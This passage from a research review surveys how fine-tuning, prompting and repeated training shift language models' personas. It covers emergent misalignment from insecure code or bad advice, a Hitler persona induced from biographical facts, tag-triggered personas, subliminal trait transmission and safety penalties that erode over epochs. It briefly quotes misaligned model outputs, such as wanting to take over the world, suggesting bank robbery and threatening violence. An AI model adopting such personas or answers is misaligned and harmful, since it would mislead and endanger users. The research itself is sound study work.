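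Experiments on models' internals also give some reason to doubt that all methods of changing behaviour are interchangeable. Confavreux and colleagues found that fine-tuning and examples in a prompt produced different activations even when accuracy was similar. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to give unsafe advice on one subject, changing only three neighbouring layers at a time. For a given rate of unsafe advice on that subject, changes to later layers generally spread less to other subjects than changes to earlier ones. Activation steering, which Bigelow and colleagues treat as a change of prior, did not follow this pattern in the model tested, Qwen2.5-14B, where it worked best in the middle layers. Different changes inside the network could still produce the same shift in log-odds, so this is weak evidence against the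 claim that these methods move the same quantity.

### A persona from biographical facts

Berczi and colleagues tested the argument with an easily recognised persona, Adolf Hitler. Earlier work on weird generalisation had shown that fine-tuning a model on harmless facts about Hitler's life could make it adopt his identity and views. Berczi and colleagues instead put the same kind of facts into a prompt, as short questions with first-person answers that never named him. They then asked the model five questions about the speaker's identity and five unrelated ones, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They asked each question 20 times in separate conversations, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers.

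With Llama 3.3 70B, the share of answers that identified the speaker as Hitler rose along an S-shaped curve and reached 50% at about six facts. The alignment score on the unrelated questions fell from about 92 out of 100 to about 53, although none of the facts was political. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score fell only from 91 to 74. With GPT-4.1, the share of Hitler answers levelled off at about 90%, and the alignment score stayed between 70 and 80. Two other open-weight models, Qwen3-Next 80B and GPT-OSS 120B, showed the same pattern but needed more facts.

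How readily a model adopted a persona depended on the persona as well as the model. GPT-4.1 adopted the Hitler persona less readily than Llama did, but after a single example it answered as the evil version of the Terminator 44% of the time, while Llama did so about 30% of the time after 32 examples. A model's prior for one persona is evidently a poor predictor of its prior for another.

Prompting failed on three datasets for which fine-tuning had worked: the names of German cities, Israeli dishes and birds. Even 90 examples in the prompt produced almost no change of persona. Berczi and colleagues suggest that these lists don't point to any single character that is common in the pretraining data. A prompt would then have nothing to select, but that doesn't explain how fine-tuning succeeded. Fine-tuning may have supplied far more evidence for a persona with a very low prior, which would fit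 the equation, or it may have built a new association, which would fit the rival view.

The team studied counter-evidence by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 90 of the facts for five epochs, then filling the prompt with ordinary assistant answers to personal questions, such as a reply that an AI has no body and so wears no glasses.

| Training | Identified as Hitler, no counter-evidence | Share of the lost alignment score recovered |
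|---|---|---|
| 2 epochs | 71% | 68% |
| 5 epochs | 99% | 14% |

The equation predicts a drop of this kind. The two identity rates are 0.9 and 4.6 in log-odds, so counter-evidence worth −5 would reduce them to 2% and 40%. But an alignment score is not a probability, so the recovery figures can't be converted into log-odds to test the fit. The 99% is also imprecise. If it comes from 100 answers, as in the prompting tests, its 95% interval runs from 2.9 to 6.3 in log-odds. So three more epochs may have simply raised the prior, or they may have made the model less sensitive to counterexamples. Plotting identity log-odds against the number of counterexamples would distinguish these explanations, because a change in the prior alone would give parallel curves.

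One result doesn't fit the idea that the effects of fine-tuning and context simply add together. After one or two epochs, the first four to eight counterexamples made the model *more* likely to identify as Hitler. Berczi and colleagues think that the question-and-answer format resembled the training data and brought out the persona before the content of the answers could suppress it. The effect of the context therefore depended on the earlier training, which had turned a neutral format into a cue for the persona.

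The team also trained a version of GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona only when a tag was present. With the tag, it identified as Hitler in 60% of answers. Tagged counterexamples lowered this to 0%, while the rate rose to 72% after untagged ones. Berczi and colleagues infer that the model keeps separate odds for tagged and untagged text, and that evidence about one does not count against the other. They produced a similar separation with a prompt alone by mixing tagged facts about Hitler with untagged assistant answers, and swapping the tags reversed it.

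The fall to 0% is clear, but the rise from 60% to 72% could be chance with two samples of 100 answers. If the separation is real, the equation needs different values for different contexts, which makes it more like the idea of context-bound patches.

The study is a forum post. It used five questions for each measure, one small judge model, and a single starting model for all the fine-tuning. The post describes the idea that prompts and fine-tuning share a log-odds scale as a postulate, and the study had not yet varied both together to fit a joint curve.

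### Role-play

A reader of the post tried to repeat the prompting experiment and raised a more basic objection. With 15 facts in the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B often commented on the exercise, for example by saying that the user seemed to be building someone's profile. The reader suspected that the model was following an implied instruction to play a part, which would make the result a poor guide to how fine-tuning changes a persona.

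Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen the same thing and that prompted personas are largely role-play. They still regard prompting and fine-tuning as two ways of selecting a persona, because many models take on the character's behaviour in both cases. The difference may be whether the model represents itself as playing a character. They use the philosopher David Chalmers's distinction between a role that a model merely plays and one it has "realized", and say their early experiments suggest that fine-tuned personas are realised to a greater degree.

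*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* only partly supports that reply. The researchers used false statements that a historical figure would have accepted, such as the claim that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. A truth probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, scored each statement on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. The researchers also had the model assert such a statement in character, challenged it, and recorded whether it stuck to the claim.

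After fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers, and with the persona's system prompt still in place, Llama 3.3 70B gave the right identity in 98.4% of answers, about as often as with the system prompt alone. Neither method changed the truth-probe scores much. Fine-tuning raised them by 0.05, and the model defended false statements only 14% of the time when challenged. In a version with emergent misalignment, the scores for false claims about historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and the model defended false statements 56% of the time. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't automatically produce anything deeper than role-play. The probes may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds, but the challenge test supports the same conclusion. The log-odds of a persona's name are evidently too narrow a measure to distinguish these cases.

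### Trained beliefs about the self

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, compared prompts and fine-tuning on a larger scale. They started from Aaron Beck's theory, the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy. It holds that a core belief about oneself, such as being incapable, shapes a person's immediate thoughts, what they notice, how they explain events and how they cope. If fine-tuning instils something like a core belief, training a model on immediate thoughts alone should also change the other three.

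The team chose six beliefs: that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the opposite of each. GPT-4o wrote about 343 short reactions to everyday events from the standpoint of each belief. The researchers then trained a separate adapter for each belief on ten open-weight models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. During training, the system prompt described the model as an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. The test was a questionnaire of 96 situations, each with six possible replies, one per belief. The models did not write answers. The researchers counted the reply with the highest average log-probability per token as the model's choice.

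All ten models chose the trained belief more often on kinds of question that training had not covered, with its share of choices rising by 14 to 24 percentage points from 16.7%. Training on neutral replies had no such effect. The change was more specific than a general shift towards gloomy or cheerful replies, because among replies with the same outlook as the trained belief, models picked the trained belief 46% to 52% of the time, compared with 33% for an even split.

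Some details fit the idea that training examples act as evidence about the speaker. Wu and colleagues presented the same sentences to Llama-3.1-8B as the model's own replies, another person's thoughts, entries in a thought record or examples on a therapy worksheet. The model learned them about equally well, but the shift was 22 points for its own replies and between 11 and 17 for the others. Replacing some of the replies with ones from a different belief weakened the effect more than replacing them with neutral ones, as expected if the replies act as evidence. The shift was also largely independent of the situation described. When the researchers subtracted each reply's score after a neutral opening, only 6 points remained in Llama-3.1-8B, and these were no longer specific to the belief. A change of prior would produce this pattern, because it adds the same amount whatever the question, but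 so would a simple preference for certain replies rather than a belief.

The models also kept 44–88% of the shift outside the training context, with either no system prompt or a standard assistant prompt. The rest apparently depended on the counselling role, so describing the effect as a single change of prior across all contexts would be too simple.

Wu and colleagues then checked for changes in behaviour. Models trained as incapable chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as models trained as capable, on factual questions that both could answer correctly. The phrase appeared in only four of the training replies for the incapable belief. Models trained as worthless were less likely to state a need of their own than models trained as worthy.

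To compare prompting with fine-tuning, the researchers described the belief in the prompt of a model that had not been fine-tuned. Some prompts also included 8 to 32 of the training examples. The best prompt for each model produced a shift of 7 to 21 points. Prompts also reproduced the behavioural effects of fine-tuning in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. The exceptions were two competence tasks in Qwen3-8B, where only fine-tuning worked. This is the broadest evidence that the two methods can have similar effects, but it shows only that the effects go in the same direction, not that they add together.

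A model might favour a reply because it resembles sentences typical of a belief, without any wider change. Wu and colleagues also checked for this by estimating how strongly a model favoured replies that expressed the given belief, with and without a control for how similar in meaning each reply was to the training text. For a persona description in the prompt, the control reduced the estimate from 0.28 to 0.02, so similarity could explain nearly all of the effect. After fine-tuning, the estimate was 0.36 without the control and 0.51 with it. Fine-tuning seems to have instilled a pattern that went beyond resemblance, while the prompt may not have.

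The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, and the comparison is not quite even because the persona description named some of the patterns that the questionnaire measures, whereas the training data showed only immediate reactions. They did not test long conversations or counter-evidence, so the study doesn't show whether the trained beliefs were harder to change than the prompted ones.

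### Training a model on its own prompted answers

Developers can deliberately make fine-tuning imitate a prompt. The method, context distillation, comes from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), which also introduced the prompt of fourteen sample conversations. The paper points out that fine-tuning on the text of a prompt is different from using the prompt. If C is the prompt, such fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce text like C, whereas prompting asks what would follow C. Context distillation instead reduces

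loss = D( p₀(X | C) ‖ p(X) )

where p₀ is the original model, p is the model in training, X is other text, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The loss reaches zero when the new model gives the same probabilities without the prompt as the original gave with it.

Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, describe a version for tasks. A model receives instructions and a problem, reasons step by step and answers. It then learns to give that answer from the problem alone. On a test of turning questions into database queries, distilling worked examples this way beat ordinary fine-tuning on them by 9%. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the model writes its own answers without the prompt, and training moves its probabilities towards those of a teacher that has the prompt,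 so the model learns from the kind of text it will produce.

Context distillation shows that a change of weights can replace a prompt, at least on inputs like those used in training. Ordinary fine-tuning may not work the same way, because context distillation deliberately trains the model to reproduce the prompt's effect. The method also suggests a simple test of the equation. Suppose that distilling the sailor prompt raises the unprompted rate to 60%, and a tester then puts the prompt back. The rate should rise to 99.5% if the effects add, because the prompt then counts twice, but stay near 60% if the prompt no longer gives the model new information.

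Character training builds on distillation. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave three models of four to eight billion parameters 11 personas, including sarcastic, loving and malicious ones. For each persona, they wrote about ten first-person statements of character. A larger model with these statements in its prompt wrote the preferred answers, and the model being trained wrote the rejected answers without them. The smaller model was then trained to favour the preferred answers, using direct preference optimisation. After this stage, it wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and was trained on them for one epoch.

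Maiya and colleagues compared character training with a system prompt and with activation steering. They added instructions to drop any role-play and answer in line with the model's real identity, then used a classifier to identify the persona in each answer. Prompted models often reverted to the usual helpful assistant. Steering was robust in two models but performed poorly in Qwen 2.5 7B, and character training was the most robust on average. A judge model rated answers from character-trained models more coherent than prompted ones in 89% of comparisons for Llama 3.1 8B and 93% for Qwen, but only 57% for Gemma 3 4B.

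However, the instruction to stop role-playing is biased as counter-evidence, because it tells a prompted model to ignore its prompt, while a model with a trained default can obey by continuing as before. The result shows that training changed what the model treats as its own character, but not how much the training added in log-odds.

A second test avoids that problem. The original model wrote the first answer in a conversation in its ordinary manner, and the trained model then answered a request to say more. The first answer could steer the trained model away from the persona without mentioning role-play. Maiya and colleagues used F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, to score how well the classifier recognised the persona in the second answer.

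| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Distillation and self-written data | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The extra stage made the persona considerably firmer. Because it also involved more training, the gain may come from the amount of data as well as its introspective content. The test did not include prompted personas, so it can't compare prompting with training.

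Character training also changed the model more than plain fine-tuning did in the tests of historical figures. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* reports that Llama 3.3 70B defended the figures' false beliefs 62% of the time after character training, compared with 14% after plain fine-tuning, and that the truth scores of those beliefs rose by 0.12 instead of 0.05. The character-trained model also denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. Prompting and plain fine-tuning did not significantly lower the truth scores of facts that the figure's era had rejected.

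## How the effect grows with repetition

How much training it takes to change a model's default behaviour depends on whether the same text recurs, new examples keep showing the same behaviour, or successive models train on one another's outputs. Three exposures to one surprising sentence can be enough for a word from it to appear in a model's answers on other subjects. But a trait passed through ten generations of models can end up much weaker than it began.

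### The same text again

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on odd passages, one at a time. One passage about hurricanes ended by associating joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model completed a sentence about the colour of polluted water by writing that it was often a muddy brown, "but it can also be vermilion". The word also appeared in descriptions of sand and human skin.

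Sun and colleagues call this effect priming, but it resembles chronic accessibility more than the temporary priming in the psychologists' experiments. The passage was no longer in the context when the word appeared, so the changed weights rather than a temporary cue caused the intrusion.

The test set, called Outlandish, has 1,320 passages written by Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each contains one of 12 keywords, which are colours, places, jobs or foods, and the passages range from plain facts to randomly ordered words. The researchers measured intrusion with sentence openings on the keyword's theme, such as other sentences about colours:

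priming score = average of (keyword's probability after training / its probability before)

If the probability of "vermilion" after a particular opening rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, it has increased 100-fold, but the model will still write the word only about once in a hundred attempts.

In the main experiments, each batch of eight training examples included the same passage for 20 to 40 batches in a row, while the model was learning to follow instructions or continuing its pretraining. The best predictor of intrusion was how probable the keyword had been in its own passage before training. Keywords with a probability below about one in a thousand tended to intrude elsewhere, while more probable ones hardly did. The pattern held in PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama models. It also appeared among the 110 passages that shared a keyword, which had the same test openings and starting probabilities, so it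 isn't simply a result of dividing by small numbers.

Three presentations were enough to produce the pattern in PaLM-2, even when they were spaced 20 batches apart. Intrusion was much weaker in sentences on other themes, such as jobs or countries, so the model had not started writing "vermilion" in every context. When Sun and colleagues put the passages in a prompt instead of training the model on them, the link between a keyword's initial probability and its intrusion was much weaker.

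One possible explanation is that a surprising word needs a larger change in the weights. Raising a word's probability from 0.00001 to nearly 1 adds 11.5 to its log-probability, while raising it from 0.1 adds only 2.3. Memorisation of the passage and intrusion did rise together over the first five updates in PaLM-2, but not in Llama or Gemma. The researchers say they still don't understand the mechanism.

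Two methods reduced intrusion. The first rewrites the passage so that intermediate ideas lead up to the surprising word and make it less improbable. For the 48 passages that had caused the most intrusion, this lowered the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM-2 and 50% in the other two models. The second discards the largest 8% of the changes to the weights. In PaLM-2 it lowered the score by a median of 96%, with memorisation largely intact and no loss on a general test of predicting Wikipedia text. Both results suggest that a model can learn a text with less intrusion, though a keyword is much simpler to contain than a manner or a character.

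### More passes over a whole dataset

Experiments with whole datasets show that extra epochs can keep changing a model's general behaviour after the trained task has stopped improving. In one test, O'Neill and colleagues used full fine-tuning to train Qwen3-8B on a support task. Its score for following general instructions fell from 0.78 before training to 0.73 after two epochs and 0.34 after eight. Across tasks, the judged quality of the trained answers rose at first and then held steady, so a developer watching only those answers would have missed the decline. Using adapters did not prevent it. Instruction-following fell with extra epochs in only about half of the combinations of model and task.

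Kopiczko and colleagues found that, with the same number of updates, training on few reasoning examples for many epochs worked better than training on more examples for fewer epochs, in both Olmo 3 and Qwen3-8B. But adding epochs to a fixed dataset also adds updates, so a fall in instruction-following after eight epochs could come from repeating examples or simply from more training.

Extra epochs can also weaken a safeguard. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice. One epoch raised the model's rate of misaligned answers on a separate set of prompts from 0% to 40%. The researchers identified 20 features in one layer's activations that could switch the misalignment on or off, and added a penalty to the training loss whenever one of these features moved in the harmful direction. The strongest penalty cut the rate to 2.8%, but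 12% of the answers became incoherent. Across six kinds of training data, a milder penalty reduced misalignment by an average of 93% with little loss of coherence.

When training continued for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties, so a test after one epoch would have made the safeguard look more durable than it was. Ustaomeroglu and Qu searched the same layer again and found other features that could now produce misalignment. Training still rewarded bad advice, and the penalty had blocked only some of the ways the network could produce it. Penalising the old and new features together kept the rate of misalignment lower.

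### Gradual and sudden change

A steady change inside a model can look sudden from outside. Suppose each update adds 0.1 to the log-odds of a behaviour that starts at a rate of 1%. After 24 updates the rate is 10%, after 46 it is 50%, and after 68 it is 90%. A tester who checks only at updates 24 and 68 will see a leap, although the training stayed the same throughout. Scoring rules with a cut-off can create the same impression. To show that a change was abrupt, researchers need frequent measurements and evidence other than the rate itself.

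In 2025, Turner and colleagues induced emergent misalignment with a very small adapter and found a sharp transition in the direction of its weights. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce this in *An Emergent Mirage*, using Qwen2.5-14B and risky financial advice. At each update, they subtracted the adapter's current weights from its weights five updates earlier and five updates later, then calculated the cosine similarity of the two differences. This is −1 if the weights keep moving in a straight line and +1 if they turn back completely.

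Risky advice did quickly make the model misaligned. But a spike in the cosine measure around update 200 did not coincide with the change in behaviour, and the measure rose and fell repeatedly whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. Rao and colleagues also saw an apparently instant return to good behaviour after only 40 safe examples. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the rapid return largely disappeared once the researchers matched their lengths. Most of these results concern one model and one subject, with eight test questions. They give good reason to doubt the cosine measure as a sign of a transition, but they don't rule out other signs.

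*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) studied the timing of the effect in GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model on insecure code and a control version on secure code. At intervals during training, they collected completions of 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and another model scored the completions for alignment. They did two training runs, and only two of the open-weight models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned than their controls in both. Three others did so in one run.

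The table covers all seven runs in which misalignment appeared. Each had about 40 updates.

| Model | Last update with no detected misalignment | Share of the coding task learned by then |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first run | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second run | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 base version | 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B, first run | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, second run | 12 | 75% |
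| Qwen3-30B base version | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment became detectable. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the misalignment to overtraining, but training ran for a single epoch of 5,400 examples, so the later updates came from new examples of insecure code rather than repeated ones.

All 12 models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, on average after learning about 39% of the task. In every case, stopping training early enough to avoid misalignment meant the model learned less than 90% of the task. The test's questions about harm and safety overlap with medical advice, so some of this misalignment may be the trained behaviour itself. Training on insecure code made models less truthful in 13 runs, and in two of these the loss of truthfulness began too early for stopping to prevent it.

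"No detected misalignment" means the difference from the control was not statistically significant, so a slow rise could have started earlier. The first DeepSeek run, however, stayed close to its control until update 8 and then worsened sharply. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite Arnold and Lörch, who found in 2025 that changes of style and persona peaked first, while alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total change in behaviour and deteriorated last. A single score can hide this order. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that the overall misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the prompts, and that a low rate can hide large changes in particular behaviours.

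### Rates inside and outside the training subject

Mukherjee and colleagues asked whether the rate of a behaviour on the subject used in training predicts its rate on other subjects. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models, Llama 3, OLMo 3 and Falcon Mamba, which range from 7 to 14 billion parameters. Some learned to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, and others learned to be sycophantic about legal or medical questions. The researchers varied the number of epochs and examples, the learning rate, the adapter size and several other settings, then measured how often each model showed the behaviour on each subject.

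To compare the rates they used the probit transform. It converts a rate p into the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1, 98% becomes about 2 and 16% becomes −1. Like log-odds, the transform stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. Writing it as Φ⁻¹, the relationship they tested is

Φ⁻¹(rate on another subject) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

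where α sets the height of the line and β its slope. The table shows what two invented lines, both with α = −1, would predict.

| Rate on the training subject | Rate on another subject, slope 0.8 | Rate on another subject, slope 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 4% | 8% |
| 50% | 16% | 16% |
| 84% | 42% | 27% |
| 98% | 73% | 42% |

For each pair of subjects, the results from all five models fell close to one line. In the main comparison of 14 pairs, each line accounted for at least 90% of the variation in the transformed rates. The figure was 97% for models trained on medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself advice. Longer training mostly moved a model further along its line, as did changes in learning rate and weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small. In Qwen2.5-14B, changing the adapter size or the weight decay changed the slope by at most 0.13.

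A line fitted to four models predicted the fifth less reliably. These predictions typically accounted for 94% of the variation in sycophancy, but only 67% in unsafe advice. OLMo 3 was the clearest exception. When models trained on unsafe sports advice answered medical questions, its slope was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the others. A developer would need measurements from their own model before relying on the line.

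Changing which layers could learn had a larger effect. Mukherjee and colleagues compared training only the first three layers with training only the last three. For unsafe advice, training the last layers gave a shallower slope in all ten pairs of subjects, and in 48 of the 50 comparisons within a single model. When models learned unsafe medical advice and answered do-it-yourself questions, the slope was 0.63 for the first layers and 0.37 for the last. Training only the first layers could spread the behaviour more than training the whole model. When OLMo 3 learned unsafe medical advice and answered questions about sports, the slope was 1.15 for the first layers, 0.82 for the whole model and 0.69 for the last layers.

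A shallower slope reduces spread to other subjects only once a behaviour is well established. In the invented table, the flatter line predicts more spread when the rate on the training subject is 16% and less when it is 84%. For sycophancy, the rate on other subjects was close to the rate on the training subject whichever layers changed, perhaps because flattery depends less on the subject than unsafe advice does.

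### What stopping early achieves

If longer training moves a model along a fixed line, stopping early limits the spread of a behaviour mainly by weakening the behaviour itself. On the steeper line in the table, stopping when the rate on the training subject is 50% instead of 98% cuts the rate elsewhere from 73% to 16%, but the model then shows the intended behaviour only half the time. A fair test of any other method has to compare models at the same rate on the training subject, because otherwise a method that only slows learning will appear to limit the spread.

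This seems to conflict with Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that models could learn most of a coding task before becoming misaligned. When they reduced GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default, the change removed 76.5% of its misalignment and kept 97.7% of its performance on the task. But a line can produce a similar pattern if it lies low enough. With α = −3 and β = 1, a rate of 84% on the training subject corresponds to 2% elsewhere, 98% to 16%, and 99.9% to 54%. A tester would see the model almost master the task before the wider behaviour became noticeable, and much of the spread would happen while the task score rose from 98% to 99.9%.

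That explanation may not reconcile the two studies, because a score for writing insecure code and the rate of unsafe advice are different measures, and the coding runs that produced consistent misalignment used far larger models. The studies agree better on medical advice, where neither found a way to keep most of the trained behaviour and avoid the spread by stopping training sooner.

Further training can still have an effect after the visible rate of a behaviour has almost stopped rising. In work by Berczi and colleagues, three more epochs at that stage made a model's Hitler persona much harder to reverse with counter-evidence.

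### Copying from one generation to the next

Repetition across generations is harder to study in commercial models because many things change between releases, as in OpenAI's history of the goblins. Researchers have therefore built small chains of models, each trained on the outputs of the one before.

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B to name the owl when someone asked for an animal. Each copy then continued sequences of numbers, and a filter removed every output that contained words. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining numbers for two epochs, and that copy generated the numbers for the next one. Earlier research had shown that a trait can pass through such data in a single step, an effect called subliminal learning. Vo and colleagues repeated the step ten times in three separate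 chains.

The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers, while the first model in each chain mentioned them in every answer to 20 questions that asked it to choose an animal. The rate averaged 55.6% after one generation of training on numbers and 21.1% after ten. After the initial drop, each generation's rate averaged about 90% of the previous one's. A measure of the trait in the models' activations fell more slowly, to roughly 57% of its starting value in the layer the researchers mainly used.

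These rates come from models trained and tested with Qwen's standard system prompt. When tested without it, the tenth-generation models mentioned owls in none of their 180 answers, even though their activations still showed the trait. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three chains because the first model in each produced plenty of usable number sequences. Across eight first models with an equally strong preference for owls, the usable share ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, so a typical chain might lose the trait much sooner.

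In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) let the trait appear openly in the training text. They studied seven traits: a mystical and effusive tone, superstitious optimism, sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy, misalignment and pessimism about Nvidia's shares. In the supervised experiments, they again started each generation from the original model and trained it on the previous generation's answers. The traits mostly held steady or faded. With enough examples per generation, the mystical tone persisted for at least 20 generations but didn't grow.

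Growth did occur in a few runs, but it was fragile. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model was trained on 24 examples and faded almost to nothing when it was trained on 26. The researchers repeated the 24-example run ten times from the same first model, changing only the later random choices, and the growth never recurred. Sycophancy grew again in five of ten such repeats, but in none when they also retrained the first model. In separate experiments with free-form documents instead of chat answers, 12 of 270 runs showed growth. Some models that grew more extreme also became incoherent, and one superstitious model ended up writing little but lucky emojis.

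Copying alone should not strengthen a trait, because each new model is trained to match the last one and does so imperfectly. However, *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes a proof that repeated self-training strengthens the biases a model started with, provided that the models learn approximately by Bayes' rule. The proof is based on research into how languages change as people pass them on. An implanted love of owls is not one of the original model's biases, so the proof suggests it would fade as each new copy shifts back towards those biases.

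Human text in the training mixture can also change the direction of the effect. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) reports an experiment with tweets by US senators. Over successive generations, political bias shrank when the human tweets were far to the left or right, grew when they were moderately left-wing and reversed when they were moderately right-wing. A model's initial bias is therefore not enough to predict how training on its outputs will change that bias.

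### Selection between generations

Roe and colleagues used direct preference optimisation to train models to favour their predecessor's answers over those of the original model, which pushes models away from the original's behaviour. In the main version, where each round started from the previous round's weights, superstitious optimism and the mystical tone grew across a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme. The judge model still rated many of the answers as coherent, although their sentences became much shorter.

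When each round restarted from the original weights, the growth mostly disappeared. It remained only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and even then it stopped after the second round. Preference training alone was not enough for reliable growth, which came from repeatedly favouring the newer answers while keeping the changes from every earlier round.

If a trait starts at 10% and copying keeps 90% of the previous rate in each generation, it falls to 6.6% after four generations. If each round instead adds 1 to the trait's log-odds, it rises to 86% after four rounds. The experiments used small models, 12 test questions per trait and an artificial rule that always preferred the newer answer, so they show how growth can happen more than how fast it would happen in a commercial product.

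Real users choose less consistently, and their tastes may change as they get used to a model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop in which users select outputs, the next model trains on the selection, and the new outputs influence what users like. If all the training data come from this loop, an output with an early advantage eventually displaces the others. If a large enough share comes from outside reference data, the loop settles on the same stable mixture of outputs from any starting point. *The Alignment Game* (2025) considers a loop in which a model's owner and the public both select outputs. The model can converge on a narrow consensus, a compromise or the owner's choice, depending on how far the owner's and the public's preferences agree.

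In a simplified example, half of a model's answers are flattering at first, and in every round users are 1.5 times as likely to select a flattering answer as a plain one. If each new model reproduces the selected mixture exactly, the share of flattering answers rises to 60% after one round and 98% after ten. If half of each round's training data instead comes from a fixed reference set in which 50% of the answers are flattering, the share settles at about 59%.

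## How a trained behaviour spreads to things that were not trained

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. This was the first demonstration of emergent misalignment. Later that year, Betley and another team showed that training on harmless data, little more than a list of old bird names, can also have wide effects. Neither training set contained an example of the wider behaviour, so simple imitation can't explain it.

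### Insecure code and bad advice

The code dataset paired 6,000 requests for Python programs with answers that contained security flaws. After training on it, some of GPT-4o's answers expressed a willingness to kill people and a desire to take over the world. A control model trained on secure code did not give such answers, so training on code alone does not explain them. The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that it was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, but 6% on 48 questions they had chosen in advance.

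Schreiber and Goldstein gave two versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 the opening "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The version trained on secure code continued with "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun. When they repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, misalignment rose most, by 23 percentage points, on a test of deception. That makes some sense, because supplying flawed code without saying so is deceptive.

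According to Marks and colleagues, training on the same insecure code no longer causes broad misalignment if the user's request explicitly asks for insecure code. The difference may be less clear in smaller models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Dickson in which models trained on insecure code requested for educational purposes were still significantly more misaligned than the original models.

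The same effect occurs in many fields besides code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), tested eight others, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions in each field and gave each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Training on the wrong answers in any field made GPT-4o misaligned across a set of 44 test prompts, while training on the correct answers did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones.

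The researchers then kept the training set at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, while for code the share had to reach 75%. A version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so the effect doesn't depend on breaking down a habit of refusing.

### Old names for birds

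The bird dataset contains 208 names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* that people no longer use. A typical example is a request for a bird species with the answer "Black-capped Titmouse", and includes no date or opinion. After fine-tuning on such examples, GPT-4.1 answered a wide range of questions as though it were living in the nineteenth century. One such model gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct only between 1876 and 1889. Audubon finished the book in 1838, when there were 26 states, so the training seems to have led the model to answer from the nineteenth century in general rather than from the date of the book.

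Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) note in *Homeopathic Learning* that Betley's team found the same data had a much weaker effect in one smaller open-weight model and no significant effect in Qwen3-8B. Clarke's team then found a way to strengthen the effect. They put the name "Michael" before each request for a bird and used an old name as the answer. They mixed 600 of these examples with up to 20,000 requests from "James" and "Alice", answered with names from the same book that are still in use. After training, they asked ten general questions, each with one of the three names in front.

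Trained on the old names alone, Qwen3-8B gave nineteenth-century answers to Michael 8.1% of the time. Adding 20,000 ordinary bird names raised the rate to 71.9%, and in Gemma-3-4b it reached 77.3%. For James and Alice, the rate stayed at or below 6.1% on average. Gemma reached only 7.7% after the same number of steps on a set with 100 old names, so the extra training steps did not cause the increase. The kind of added data also mattered, because the persona almost never appeared when the researchers used general instructions instead of bird names.

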